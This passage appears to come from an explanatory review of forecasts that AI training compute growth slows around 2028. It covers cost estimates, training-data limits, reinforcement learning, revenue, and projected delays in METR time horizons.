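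*Slowdown After 2028* puts the slowdown a little earlier and is more pessimistic about growth afterwards. Its author estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems grows 3.55-fold a year, while their cost grows 2.35-fold. At that rate, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which the author considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. Once budgets stop growing, computing power would grow only through better price-performance, at about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take 22 years.

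A commenter objected that slower investment would force chipmakers to cut their profit margins, and that chip production would keep growing. The author replied that eliminating the avoidable margins might reduce the cost of a system by about 60 per cent, which saves less than three years:

log(1 ÷ 0.38) ÷ log(1.4) ≈ 2.9 years

The author also doubted that developers would have enough text to train on. Mixture-of-experts models save compute but need more text. By the post's estimate, a 2026 model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP could ideally use 400 trillion tokens, while the largest disclosed datasets contained about 40 trillion. Using the same text up to five times works nearly as well as using new text, but this would supply only about half of the 400 trillion tokens.

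Reinforcement learning might be another use for the compute. The author feared that it mostly makes models more reliable at things they can already do. In one study, trained models did better with only a few attempts at a problem, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. That evidence dates from early 2025, before coding agents became good enough to drive the revenue growth that You and Bye describe. The agents' success makes a strict limit on the value of such training less likely, although it doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities.

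The post's financial forecast depends on AI not becoming a transformative commercial success by about 2029. Combined revenue has passed $100 billion a year since the post was published. That revenue makes a $140 billion system look much less extreme than it did in 2025, but it is weaker support for the $770 billion system.

OpenAI's own forecasts also pointed to a slowdown. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used its reported spending plans up to 2030 and found that compute growth would slow from about 2028. They then estimated the effect on time horizons, a measure from the research organisation METR of how long a task AI can complete, judged by the time it takes a skilled person. In their model,

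future growth in time horizon = future growth in compute × (past growth in time horizon ÷ past growth in compute)

If compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. AI that can complete a month-long task half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the delay would be seven years. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments, rather than researchers' labour, limits how fast algorithms improve. If AI systems can do enough of the research to find better algorithms without much more compute, the delays would be shorter.
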